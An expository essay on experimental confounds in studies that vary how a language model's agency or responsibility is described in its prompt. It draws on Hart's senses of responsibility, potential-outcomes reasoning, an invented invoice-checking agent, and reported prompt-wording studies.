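# Experimental confounds when varying a language model's described agency or responsibility

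## What is varied when a model is described as an agent or as responsible

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue any text it receives. Companies use these models to build chat assistants and agents. In an agent, the model can act, for instance by sending a message or editing a file, then observe the result and act again. Both assistants and agents behave differently depending on the text the model receives, which often includes a description of the model itself. In a framing study, researchers change how they describe the model or its situation, keep the task the same and measure whether the behaviour changes. In an agency framing, they tell the model how far it chooses and acts for itself. In a responsibility framing, they tell the model that it is accountable for a task or an outcome, alone or with others.

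If one line about responsibility made an agent catch more errors, developers could add that line to every agent they run. But the result would be hard to interpret, because a sentence about agency or responsibility usually conveys something else too, and because both words have several meanings.

### Prompts, conditions and confounds

The description usually sits in the system prompt. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) describes the common arrangement, in which the developer sets out the scenario and the agent's role in a system prompt, which takes precedence over a separate user prompt containing the task. The agent then calls tools, which are functions that run on a computer and return a result, until it calls a tool that ends the run or reaches a limit on the number of calls. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) complain in *Benevolent Dictators?* that many studies in which models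 play personas overlook the role of the system prompt. In their own experiments with dictator games, in which one player decides alone how to split a sum with another, the system prompt significantly affected the models' behavior.

A default system prompt may already describe the model as responsible. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) manually checked the default prompt of smolagents, a software framework for building agents, for anything that might push an agent towards deception. It found one candidate, an encouraging line that includes the words "You're in charge of solving the task", and accepted it as standard practice. That seems reasonable for the paper's purpose, but a researcher who adds "you are responsible" to this prompt is comparing more responsibility with less, without a condition that assigns none.

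A condition is one version of the set-up that the experimenter compares with others, and the outcome is whatever the experimenter measures in each. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support the agency of their human users, includes a simple example. Nine models answered 600 test items under four conditions: no system prompt at all, and prompts labelled "helpful", "autonomy" and "direct". The outcome was a score that another model, o3, gave to each response. Scores moved with the prompt, while the gap between the leading models and the rest stayed. (The autonomy in the label is the user's, which is a fair warning about the vocabulary.)

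In a drug trial with random assignment, chance decides who gets the drug, so the two groups differ at the start only by luck. In a framing study, chance similarly decides which tasks the model gets under which prompt. Unlike most drug trials, a framing study can also give the same model the same task under both prompts, without the model remembering the other attempt. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) lists the requirements: a new session for every trial, memory switched off, a single request and reply, and a check that no leftover system prompt is present. Answers can still vary between runs because the software usually picks each next word partly by chance, so one run per prompt gives little evidence about the effect of the framing.

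Random assignment supports a causal claim about the whole prompt. If the model behaves differently under the second text, and chance is an unlikely explanation, then swapping the texts caused the difference. Random assignment can't show which part of the text caused it, because all the parts were swapped together.

A confound is something that differs between conditions along with the intended factor and could itself produce the result. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports an example from two studies of an AI agent that helps people reflect on their careers. Participants in the first study found the agent repetitive, so the trial team rewrote its system prompt before the second study, which had new participants. Any difference in the agent's behaviour between the studies could therefore come from the new prompt, the new participants or both, and the paper treats such differences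 only as descriptive.

If the team had instead assigned one pool of people at random to the two prompts, this would have removed the difference in people, but the prompts would still have differed in several ways at once. The rewrite changed "career reflection facilitator" to "conversation partner", cut replies to one or two sentences, and had the participant give the closing summary instead of the agent. The effect of the new title therefore could not be separated from the effects of the other changes. Studies of agency and responsibility framing have this confound within the prompts far more often than a confound between groups of people.

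### Senses of agency

In philosophy and everyday speech, agency is roughly the ability to choose among actions for reasons. Engineers often use the word in a more practical sense. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "agency" for the reach of the actions available to a system, and "autonomy" for how control, review and responsibility are split between system and human, including whether a human must approve an action. These can vary separately. By these definitions, an agent that can move money out of a company's bank account but needs a signature for each transfer has high agency and low autonomy. Whether an action can be undone is also part of agency, because requiring a signature doesn't make a transfer easier to reverse.

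*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks autonomy by what remains for the user to do. At the lowest of its five levels, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for particular tasks. At the fourth, the user is an approver whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. At the fifth, the user only observes, with an activity log and an emergency off switch. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists this scale alongside two others, one based on the agent's task performance and the other on its role towards the user. "More autonomous" may therefore mean either less supervised or better at the tasks.

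Permission is probably the easiest of these to vary alone. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of shopping agents, kept the system prompt, the output format and the agent's description of itself fixed. It changed only the user's standing instruction, in five steps from "buy only if certain, else ask" to "just buy the best match". But the most restrictive instruction both withdraws permission and demands certainty, and an agent might respond to either.

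Giving a model latitude without a task is a separate manipulation. *Read and Ignore* (2026) placed self-directed agents in public-service scenarios with prompts labelled "freedom" and "no-goal". Under the same freedom prompt in an environmental scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 read each file once and finished at turn 9, while a Mistral model repeated its actions for all 50 turns and was still re-reading the opening file at the end. A model without a task must still find something to do, and what it does apparently depends a good deal on the model.

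### Senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote about the word "responsibility" throughout his career. In *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'*, a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*, Boxer (2014) counts eight essays on it, of which only the last attempts a full classification. Hart settled on four senses: role-responsibility, causal responsibility, liability-responsibility and capacity-responsibility.

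He introduces them with the story of a drunken sea captain. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, which was the duty of his role. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacities of a normal adult. A court found him criminally responsible, which is legal liability, and he is morally responsible for many deaths, which is moral liability. The captain always blamed the winter storms, which can be responsible only in the causal sense.

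Hart used "role" broadly. In his view, if two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has taken on a responsibility. He was less sure that a soldier ordered to pick up one piece of litter has a responsibility. He guessed that people speak of responsibilities when a duty is fairly complex and needs care over a long time. If he is right, "you are responsible for checking invoices" differs from "check this invoice" in more than tone, because it suggests a whole area to look after.

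"Responsible" can also be praise, as in "a responsible person", meaning someone who takes duties seriously. Hart classed this as role-responsibility. Boxer argues that it is a separate sense, because its opposite is "irresponsible", whereas the opposite of having a role-responsibility is not having one, and because "legally" cannot modify it. The distinction is useful for writing prompts, since "You are a responsible agent" describes a good character, while "You are the agent responsible" assigns a job or perhaps a fault.

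The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets aside duties and discusses when others may properly hold a person accountable for what she did. It uses two cases to distinguish this from causation. Young children cause outcomes without meeting the requirements for moral responsibility. A man who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect has caused it just as much as if he had known, but he may well not be to blame.

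Writers on AI have taken up Hart's scheme, but *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) leaves out capacity-responsibility, the possession of understanding, reasoning and self-control, because its framework assumes that people have those capacities. That is reasonable when the question is which people should answer for a machine, but when an experimenter tells the machine that it is responsible, whether it has those capacities is in doubt. *What's my role?* (2024) calls an automated driving system responsible for the driving while it is switched on, but only in the sense that driving is its role. The two papers also differ on causation. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* makes it a necessary condition of legal liability, while *What's my role?* notes that a party can bear vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution, as an employer sometimes does for an employee.

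Moral status is a separate matter that isn't on Hart's list. Something has moral status if its own interests count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, non-human animals and very young children generally lack the capacities that moral responsibility requires. But hardly anyone concludes that a baby's pain doesn't matter. So if one prompt presents the model as someone and another presents it as a tool, the first may suggest moral status without changing any duty.

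Studies that use the word "responsibility" may vary different things. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), which tests whether framing can draw an agent into collusion over a long assignment, treats responsibility attribution as assigning credit or blame for an outcome, which is closest to Hart's liability sense. The smolagents line about being in charge of the task is closer to his role sense.

### The invoice checker, an invented example

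An invented experiment illustrates these differences. A company uses an agent to check invoices from its suppliers. Some invoices are faulty, for example because they charge for goods nobody ordered or have the wrong total. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and records it. It may also alert a supervisor, and the outcome measured is whether it does.

The sentences below are also invented. Each is meant to convey one of the six ideas to this agent, and as little as possible of the other five.

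| Idea | Sentence in the prompt | Hart's term |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to choose | You can weigh reasons and decide between options. | Capacity-responsibility |
| Permission to act without approval | You may reject an invoice without asking anyone. | None |
| Causal contribution | The company pays every invoice you let through. | Causal responsibility |
| Assigned duty | Your job is to compare each invoice with its order. | Role-responsibility |
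| Liability to blame | If a faulty invoice gets through, the blame is yours. | Liability-responsibility |
| Moral status | Your own interests matter. | None |

A prompt can give an agent a duty without discretion, or discretion without blame. "Alert the supervisor to every invoice above 10,000 euros" gives the agent a duty but no discretion, since there is nothing to judge. "Use your judgement; the finance team answers for any mistake" gives it discretion but no blame. Real governance schemes also give agents discretion without blame. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ties the autonomy an organisation allows its agents to the accountability it is willing to assume. At the top of its five levels, agents act on delegated authority within set policies, and the organisation still accepts the accountability. An experimenter can also vary one of these ideas while holding others fixed.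 In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) varied whether responsibility was individual or collective and kept the text on blame and on the duty to report unchanged.

The six sentences also differ in whether writing them can make them true. A developer can create a permission or a duty by writing it down, much as the two mountaineers did by agreeing. Causal contribution depends on how the company has set up its systems. If nobody reads the alerts, telling the agent that it protects the company's money doesn't make it true. Blame requires somebody who will actually blame the agent. If a model lacks interests of its own or the capacity to weigh reasons, no sentence in a prompt can supply them. Part of a responsibility framing may therefore work as an instruction, while another part is a claim that could be false.

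A framing study measures how a model responds to a description, so it does not need to settle whether the description is true. Nor does it need a theory of free will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many everyday questions about responsibility, such as what falls within a person's sphere or who is fit for a role, have little to do with the debate over free will. If an agent sends more alerts after reading that it is responsible, that change does not make it responsible in any sense beyond the one the prompt assigned.

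### Two prompts and what differs between them

Suppose an experimenter writes two system prompts. Prompt A reads "You are a tool that processes invoices." Prompt B reads "You are an autonomous agent. You are responsible for your decisions and for the people they affect." Everything else, including the model, invoices, tools and user prompt, is the same in both conditions. This example is made up, but real studies have used similar contrasts, such as the comparison of a tool framing with "scaffolded agency" in *Presume Competence* (2026).

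The experimenter would like to say that B describes the model as an agent and A does not. Here is what changes:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 words, one sentence | 17 words, two sentences |
| Name for the model | A tool | An autonomous agent |
| "You" and "your" | Once | Three times |
| Permission | None stated | "Autonomous" suggests acting without approval |
| Duty | To process invoices | To answer for decisions and look after people |
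| Affected people | Absent | Present |
| The task | Present | Absent |

The difference in the last row is a drafting accident of a kind that also occurs in real prompts. B could include the invoices without changing how it describes the model's agency.

One sentence of B also uses "responsible" in two senses. The agent is responsible for its decisions, which sounds like what the doctors or the court meant by the word. It is also responsible for the people those decisions affect, which is a duty of care like the captain's for his passengers. A model could respond to only one of these senses.

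If the agent sends more alerts under B, the experimenter's explanation is that a model that sees itself as a decision-maker examines its decisions more carefully. But B may also change what the model thinks it is permitted to do, which could raise or lower the number of alerts. An agent at the approver level of the autonomy scale consults a human when it meets a risk, in this case by sending an alert. An agent at the observer level proceeds without asking. If "autonomous" lowers the number of alerts and "responsible" raises it, the two effects could cancel, and the experimenter would wrongly report that the prompt had no effect.

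Several other explanations fit the same result:

- The effect belongs to these particular words. Another sentence with the same meaning, "you act on your own and must answer for what you do", might produce a smaller effect or none.
- Ten extra words did it, or the repeated "you", or the fact that the weightiest phrase comes last. Seventeen words on some dull subject might do as much.
- The mention of people did it. "You are a tool that processes invoices. Consider the people affected" contains no agency at all and might bring the same alerts.
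- The model worked out what the experiment was for. A prompt about responsibility followed by a faulty invoice looks rather like a test of whether the agent will report the fault.
- The agent became jumpier and no better at telling good invoices from bad. In that case the alerts on sound invoices would go up too.
- It was luck. The model's output varies between runs, some invoices are harder than others, and a few dozen trials can show a gap that the next few dozen don't.

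A similar doubt applies to the outcome. If the experimenter had only asked the agent how likely it was to report a faulty invoice, without giving it one, B might have raised the stated likelihood without changing the number of alerts the agent would send.

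## Why one sentence about agency changes several things at once

The claim that prompt B causes more alerts than prompt A compares what the agent would do with the same invoice under each prompt. Statisticians call these two results potential outcomes. Let $Y_i(A)$ be 1 if invoice $i$ leads to an alert under prompt A and 0 if it doesn't, and define $Y_i(B)$ the same way for prompt B. The effect of switching from prompt A to prompt B on that invoice is $Y_i(B) - Y_i(A)$, and the average effect is the mean of these differences over all the invoices.

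An agent may send an alert on one run and not on the next, so it makes more sense to compare the probabilities of an alert, $p_i(A)$ and $p_i(B)$, than fixed outcomes of 0 or 1. The epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman objects to the common assumption that each case has a fixed potential outcome under each treatment, arguing that real outcomes are stochastic. The statistics blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026) supports her objection, which clearly applies to language models.

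### Many wordings, many effects

Both probabilities have definite values because A and B are exact texts. "Described agency", however, covers the many ways an experimenter could describe the model as an agent, and these may not all have the same effect.

Medical researchers have the same problem. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that a treatment researchers define as one thing may have several versions, each of which can affect the same person differently. The person then has no unique potential outcome under "the treatment". Following Tyler VanderWeele, epidemiologists use the term "treatment variation irrelevance" for the assumption that differences between versions don't affect the outcome.

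*Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out that donor livers differ in quality, so a patient's survival after "a transplant" depends on which liver it is. The control condition doesn't vary in this way, since there is only one version of going without a transplant. In a framing study, the control condition varies too, because it is also a text and there are many ways to call a model a tool.

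Suppose the experimenter tests three agent wordings and two tool wordings on the same invoices. The alert rates are invented, and each cell gives the difference in percentage points.

| | Tool wording 1 (25%) | Tool wording 2 (35%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wording 1 (30%) | +5 | −5 |
| Agent wording 2 (40%) | +15 | +5 |
| Agent wording 3 (55%) | +30 | +20 |

An experimenter who happened to pick the first agent wording and the second tool wording would report that agency reduces alerts. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) defines the counterfactual outcome before linking it to observed data. That order matters here because testing more invoices would make each of the six numbers more precise without showing which is the effect of agency.

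Language models react to differences this small. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a test of moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. Given this result, it would be rash to assume that "autonomous agent" and "independent decision-maker" are interchangeable.

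### Adding up the changes, and when the sum fails

Even for one fixed pair of prompts, the difference in alerts mixes several contributions. If these simply add up, then

$$\Delta = a + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_k$$

where $\Delta$ is the observed difference in the alert rate, $a$ is the intended effect of describing the model as an agent, and each $c$ is the effect of another change, such as the extra words, the mention of people or the missing task. The experiment measures only $\Delta$. If B brings 10 points more alerts, $a$ could be 10 with everything else at zero. It could also be 0, or even −5 with the other changes contributing 15.

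The sum fails when the effect of one part depends on whether another is present. Here are invented alert rates for prompts that vary only the description of the model and the mention of affected people:

| | People not mentioned | People mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 20% | 30% |
| Agent | 25% | 50% |

The agent description alone adds 5 points and the mention of people alone adds 10, but together they add 30. The remaining 15 points come from the interaction between the two and can't be attributed to either one alone. The agent description therefore adds 5 points when the prompt leaves people out and 20 when it mentions them, and both figures are correct. This pattern is plausible, since a reminder about people may matter little to a model whose prompt gives it no decisions to make.

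Whether the parts interact can depend on the scale. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, insists that researchers specify the comparison and choose an appropriate scale before they discuss interaction. Suppose the rate is 10 percent with neither part, 20 percent with either part alone and 30 percent with both. Each part adds 10 percentage points whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction on that scale, but there is one on the ratio scale because each part alone doubles the rate and both together triple it instead of quadrupling it.

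An experiment with only prompts A and B fills two of the four cells, the tool without people and the agent with people. The prompts also differ in at least seven respects, from length to the missing task. If an experimenter could switch each of the seven on and off separately, there would be $2^7 = 128$ prompts, of which the experiment used two. Some of these differences can't be separated, because adding a mention of people also adds words.

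### What the model infers from the sentence

The extra changes described so far are all visible in the prompt. A model may also respond to something that one prompt suggests but neither mentions.

Political scientists met this problem in surveys about imaginary situations. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) discusses a survey about a country that is developing nuclear weapons. The survey calls the country "a democracy" for some respondents and "not a democracy" for others, then asks whether they would support attacking it. The researchers want to measure the effect of believing that the country is democratic. But the label also changes beliefs about where the country is, because many democracies are in Europe, and people may be reluctant to attack a European country for other reasons.

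Dafoe and colleagues call the missing condition information equivalence. Let $Z_i$ be the version of the text that respondent $i$ receives, and let $G_i$ be that person's beliefs about background features of the situation. Information equivalence requires

$$G_i(Z_i = 1) = G_i(Z_i = 0) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The text may change the belief under study but must leave every relevant background belief unchanged. Random assignment doesn't ensure this, because the text itself causes the change in belief. If the text also changes background beliefs, the measured effect need not be related to the one the researchers wanted to measure. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found signs that the researchers were aware of this problem in only 14% of them.

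They also predict which beliefs will change. If respondents know roughly which features occur together in the real world and update sensibly, a text about one feature will shift their beliefs about every feature correlated with it. The confounds that trouble observational studies of democracy and war, such as trade and geography, should then also appear in the survey. Researchers can check for this with a placebo test that asks about a background feature that should be the same in both conditions.

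This suggests another explanation for the extra invoice alerts. People tend to stress responsibility when mistakes are expensive or when nobody else will catch them, so a model trained on human writing may treat prompt B as a sign that faulty invoices are common or that no second check exists. More alerts would then be a reasonable response to a riskier workplace, regardless of how the prompt describes the model. A placebo test would be to ask the agent, under each prompt, how many invoices are probably faulty and whether anyone reviews them later.

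### A price that changed the market

Even changing a single number in a prompt can change several things at once, as Gui and Toubia (2025) found in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They used a GPT-4o mini model to simulate shoppers and tested 40 supermarket products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price. Each prompt gave one price and did not mention that an experimenter had chosen it.

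The model first had to fill in blanks about the situation. As the stated price rose, so did its answers for the price the simulated customer had paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired. An experiment on price should hold these fixed, even though they vary together in real shops. The price paid last time can't depend on today's price.

Gui and Toubia next asked the model whether the customer would buy, 50 times for each product and price. Among about 1,000 human respondents, purchases fell as the price rose. The model's purchases rose and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. This was apparently because the model inferred a different market at higher prices, but the study shows the inferred changes and the odd demand curve separately and doesn't prove that one produced the other.

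Stating the background only partly solves the problem. Adding demographic details about the customer improved the results but did not fully correct them. For Coca-Cola, Gui and Toubia also stated a fixed price for the competing product. The simulated customers then bought whenever Coca-Cola cost the same or less and refused whenever it cost more, because mentioning the rival price had made it artificially salient. A real group of shoppers would not switch so sharply. In another test, they increased the number of personal characteristics in stages from 14 to 30, and accuracy improved at first and then got worse.

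Similarly, an experimenter who worries that B implies a high error rate might add "about 2% of invoices are faulty" to both prompts. That would remove one difference in background assumptions, but the agent might then limit its alerts to about 2% of invoices.

Gui and Toubia attribute the problem to ambiguous prompts. A prompt that gives a price of $4.99 could be a question about what customers do when someone sets the price to $4.99, or about what they do in shops where it happens to be $4.99, and the answers differ. Their preferred remedy is to tell the model that the price was random and give the range. This reduced prediction error in every model they tested, by 1% to over 60%. However, they also changed the model's role, from a customer in the prompt without the disclosure to an expert in predicting customers in the prompt with it. This makes their test a compound treatment too, and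 some of the gain may come from the new role.

Dafoe and colleagues had found something similar with people. Asking respondents to think about the scenario in the abstract didn't help. Specifying details balanced beliefs about those details and their close correlates, but not other background beliefs. Writing a random or haphazard cause into the story, so that the country's form of government arose by accident, tended to balance all the background beliefs, though it raised other issues. The equivalent in a framing study would be to tell the agent that its description was picked at random, but this would also tell the agent that it is in an experiment.

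In the pricing case, Gui and Toubia wanted the model to predict human shoppers, so an invented market made its answers wrong. In a framing study, the model itself is the subject, so whatever it infers from prompt B is part of B's effect. These inferences don't bias the estimate of B's total effect, but they weaken the case for attributing that effect to the description of agency.

### Naming one trait and moving another

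In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using descriptions of people. They had models make choices on behalf of a user with a stated personality and tested whether changing one trait would also change unrelated choices.

In the first experiment, eight commercial and open models received a profile of a fairly cautious user, with or without an added clause about favouring uncertain outcomes with possible gains. The models then answered 16 questions about style, such as whether the user would want a vivid phone wallpaper or a plain one, 20 times each. Although the clause didn't mention colour or design, it moved the answers towards the bolder option in all eight models, by an average of 43 percentage points, with shifts in individual models ranging from 10 to 80 points.

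Not every trait did this. On a separate set of rating questions given to two of the models, a risk-seeking description moved answers away from the middle of the scale 99% of the time, compared with 12% for descriptions of someone punctual or attentive to detail. So the shift depended on what the description meant. Describing a model as having responsibility may likewise bring out other traits that usually accompany responsibility in human writing, such as caution or formality.

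Ren and colleagues then tried to fix this by stating the other trait outright. They gave five open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) 477 constructed scenarios in which the user's attitude to risk or to waiting should have had no bearing on a choice about colour or sound. They counted a scenario as shifted if reversing that attitude changed the probabilities of the two answers by more than 0.15. When they gave the user a definite taste in the prompt, such as for muted colours, at most 3.6% of scenarios shifted. When they stated instead that the user had no consistent preference, 37.7% to 76.3% shifted, depending on the model.

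The definite taste worked because it settled the answer, so the other trait could not change it. A declaration of neutrality leaves the choice open, and the trait still influences it. Ren and colleagues separately tried limiting the scope of the description by stating that the user's attitude to risk had no implications for unrelated tastes. That didn't consistently remove the shift either, so adding a line such as "this description has no bearing on how cautious you should be" may not remove the unwanted effects of an agency framing.

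Invented labels shifted models' answers in tests by Ren and colleagues. In one test, they described a user type, DAX-7, only through examples of risky choices. The label moved answers about style by 9.13 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of an answer), about as much as the words "risk-seeking" did, at 9.06. Another code, ZIV-4, still moved style answers by 1.59, far less than the real trait did, even though the prompt explicitly called it arbitrary and without behavioural meaning. In a related test on three commercial models, the supposedly arbitrary label moved answers towards plainer options by 0.80 out of a possible 2. But its definition contained a rule about preferring options with short names that came early in the list, and Ren and colleagues concede that it was not a null control. Experimenters who want a neutral label for comparison therefore have to test whether it affects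 answers.

The control text can also hide an effect. In the first experiment, a "cautious" clause had no measurable effect because the profile it was added to already described a careful user. With the two careful clauses removed from that profile, the same word lowered bold choices by 10 to 46 points in six open-weight models. If the invoice company's tool prompt already contains instructions to be thorough, a responsibility framing may have little further effect.

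Two more findings suggest that these unwanted shifts are hard to detect and remove. The models could usually report the stated neutrality correctly while making choices that ignored it. In 515 of 800 tests on fresh questions, a model identified the user's preference state at least 90% of the time and still shifted its choice by more than the threshold. A placebo test that measures only the agent's stated beliefs could therefore miss a change in its behavior. Ren and colleagues also intervened on attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier words. Blocking the route from the risk description to the choice removed most of the unwanted shift, but the intended effect on risky decisions collapsed as well.

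All of these experiments describe a user, and none describes the model as an agent or as responsible. They show how easily a sentence about one trait changes other behaviour, but researchers have to test how far this applies to the specific wording of the agency framing in each study.

### Three claims an experimenter can defend

Epidemiologists have argued for years about obesity, a cause with many versions. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Hernán and Taubman pointed out that lowering a group's weight may affect mortality differently depending on whether people exercise or have liposuction. They think it makes no sense to attribute 100,000 deaths a year to obesity without naming an intervention. The responses to this problem also apply quite well to prompts.

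One response is to specify the treatment more narrowly. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed, which needs a more precise definition because breastfeeding may last for weeks or many months and may or may not include other food. Critics doubt that this process has a clear end. In *Authors' Reply to*, a response to a group of correspondents, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) ask what makes an intervention well defined. For prompts, an experimenter can answer by publishing the exact text, the model version and the settings. "Replacing A with B raised alerts by 10 points" is then a clear claim about the two texts, but not about agency.

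To draw conclusions about agency itself, an experimenter needs similar results from different wordings. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a similar argument about weight loss from Yanovski and colleagues. Researchers can't randomly assign people to lose weight. They can only assign them to programmes that may cause weight loss and may also improve health in other ways. But if several programmes work through different mechanisms and bring similar benefits, weight loss becomes a more credible explanation for those benefits.

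For this to work with prompts, the wordings have to differ in their side content. If ten agency framings all mention affected people, they can all produce the same result because of that mention. The experimenter also needs to know how much paraphrasing alone changes the alert rate. Even consistent results can't remove an inference that comes with every wording. If any mention of responsibility suggests that mistakes are serious, all the wordings will lead to more alerts for that reason.

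The most modest general claim is an average over a stated list of wordings. With equal weights, the three agent wordings above average 41.7% and the two tool wordings 30%, a difference of 11.7 points. If the third agent wording gets half the weight, the difference becomes 15 points. Weights matter in obesity research too. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* notes that losing weight from the waist probably has different consequences from losing it from the hips, so the effect of weight loss depends on the mix of the two in the population. Experimenters should therefore publish the list and the weights, and preferably choose them to match how developers actually write prompts. They should also report the separate results, because the average hides the pair of wordings in which the effect ran the other way.

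For most framing studies, the average effect across wordings is probably the best target, because it covers more than one sentence and doesn't require every wording to have the same effect. Results support a conclusion about agency itself only if they agree across wordings that differ in their other content. Even then, any inferences that all the wordings invite need separate checks.

### Whether the bundle is what matters

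A developer might object that these distinctions don't matter in practice. Every verbal treatment is compound, since no sentence conveys exactly one idea, and companies deploy whole prompts, not isolated concepts. On this view, if B catches more faulty invoices, the company should use B without working out which component helped. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* makes a similar complaint, arguing that strictly requiring well-specified interventions would stop researchers from calling obesity, high blood pressure or a gene a cause of anything, although epidemiologists have long studied such causes successfully.

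The reply is right about informational effects, which Dafoe and colleagues define as effects on how people react to a text as presented. They distinguish these from epistemic effects, which concern a change in one belief with background beliefs held constant. Their example of an informational effect is whether support for an anti-poverty programme changes when a survey calls it "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor". Anything else that "welfare" brings to mind counts as part of the effect. A company choosing between A and B is also asking about an informational effect, and a randomised comparison answers its question for the model and invoices tested.

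The defence doesn't support the explanation that "the agent was more careful because the prompt described it as a decision-maker", or a general recommendation to use agency language in other prompts. It doesn't even support an edited version of B. If the mention of people caused most of the increase in alerts and somebody later cuts it to save words, the alerts may fall again even though the description of agency remains.

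A bundle's effect may also depend on surrounding text that looks irrelevant. In another experiment by Ren and colleagues, models chose between two investment funds for users with high or low appetites for risk, and the prompt stated that the brochure colours were random and that the user had no colour preference. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, risk appetite changed the rate of choosing that fund by an average of 95.0 points across five models, compared with 69.5 when the colours were swapped. Three of the models accounted for the gap, and the other two showed almost none. A company that tests prompt B with one invoice template would be wise to repeat the comparison if it redesigns the template.

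## Whether the result survives a different wording

Arslan's experiment on individual and collective responsibility directly tests how much wording matters, because it used three wordings of each framing. One of the two models responded strongly to one wording and barely to the other two.

### Six agents and a planted defect

The experiment simulated a supply chain with six links: raw material certification, manufacture, inspection, freight, the distributor and the shop. One agent handled each link and filed a report, in which it could flag a problem. A run counted as escalated if any of the six agents did so. In half of the runs, Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five links. Some defects were quantities that contradicted earlier figures, and others were missing records. Every faulty case had a matching case without the defect, which was used to count false alarms. No agent saw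 another's report, so one agent's flag could not make another less likely to flag a problem.

Three things varied. The six links belonged to one, three or six companies. The framing text made agents responsible for flagging anomalies either individually, with no option to delegate, or collectively. In half of the conditions, the same individual or collective language was about documentation instead of responsibility. Arslan calls this documentation version a semantic control. An agent might react to any text that singles it out, in which case both versions should show the same effect.

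Together these make 12 conditions. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each received 345,600 requests: 480 cases × 12 conditions × 2 versions (faulty and clean) × 5 repetitions × 6 agents. Every case went through all 12 conditions, so no condition could have more of the hard cases than another, and the three wordings rotated across the cases.

### The failed prediction and the gap behind it

Arslan registered a prediction publicly before collecting the data. It came from the idea of diffusion of responsibility, according to which people in a group do less because each can leave the task to the others. The gap between individual and collective responsibility should therefore widen as the chain grows, and by more than the gap in the documentation control. (Arslan writes of chain length, but every chain had six links. What grew was the number of companies sharing them.)

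The gap did not widen. The registered estimate of the extra widening was 1.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini (95% confidence interval −3.1 to 5.2) and −1.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 (−4.1 to 1.5).

A gap that stays the same size would also produce this result, and Arslan found such a gap in a further analysis. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the gap was 3.8 points with one company, 3.6 with three and 4.0 with six. This part of the study is exploratory because Arslan had not registered a test of the gap itself. The table gives the gap for each wording as the individual score minus the collective score, in points on the discrimination index (the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false alarms).

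| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | All wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, responsibility | +9.3 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, responsibility | +9.6 | +5.2 | +2.8 | +5.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, documentation | −3.6 | −5.5 | −4.5 | −4.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, documentation | −4.7 | −3.0 | −6.2 | −4.7 |

If Arslan had written only wording 1, the paper would have reported a gap of more than 9 points in both models. With only wording 2, it would have reported a gap of less than 1 point for GPT-4.1 Mini, indistinguishable from zero. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap differed from zero under all three wordings, but the largest was more than three times the smallest.

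A semantic control ought to show little or no effect, but making the documentation duty individual lowered the index under every wording and in both models. Perhaps an agent that has to look after the paperwork alone pays less attention to defects, though the experiment doesn't test this. The drop complicates the usual step of subtracting the control from the treatment. Arslan reports that the difference between the two domains remains when wording 1 is excluded, at 6.1 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 8.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But for GPT-4.1 Mini, about 5 of the 6.1 points come from the fall in the documentation rows and only about 1 from a rise in the responsibility row, so a reader who saw only the subtracted figure would attribute to responsibility a difference that arose mainly in the control.

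### Emphasis as an explanation

Wording 1 is the most insistent of the three, with three emphatic clauses where the others have one each. It states that the agent is "personally and individually responsible", that this holds however many other companies are involved, and that the responsibility is "yours alone". Arslan suggests that the effect varies with the amount of emphasis, but adds that this interpretation was made after the results were known and rests on three points, so it isn't evidence of a dose-response relationship.

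That caution is justified, because two of the wordings have the same number of emphatic clauses. The data therefore contain only two levels of emphasis, and any other feature unique to wording 1 would explain the result equally well. Even if emphasis made no difference, the most emphatic of three wordings would have a one in three chance of producing the largest gap. The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because both received the same texts.

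The wordings may also differ in more than emphasis, contrary to what Arslan says. Wording 1 tells the agent that its responsibility "does not depend on what anyone else does". This is emphatic, but it also advises the agent, in effect, not to assume that a later inspector will catch the fault.

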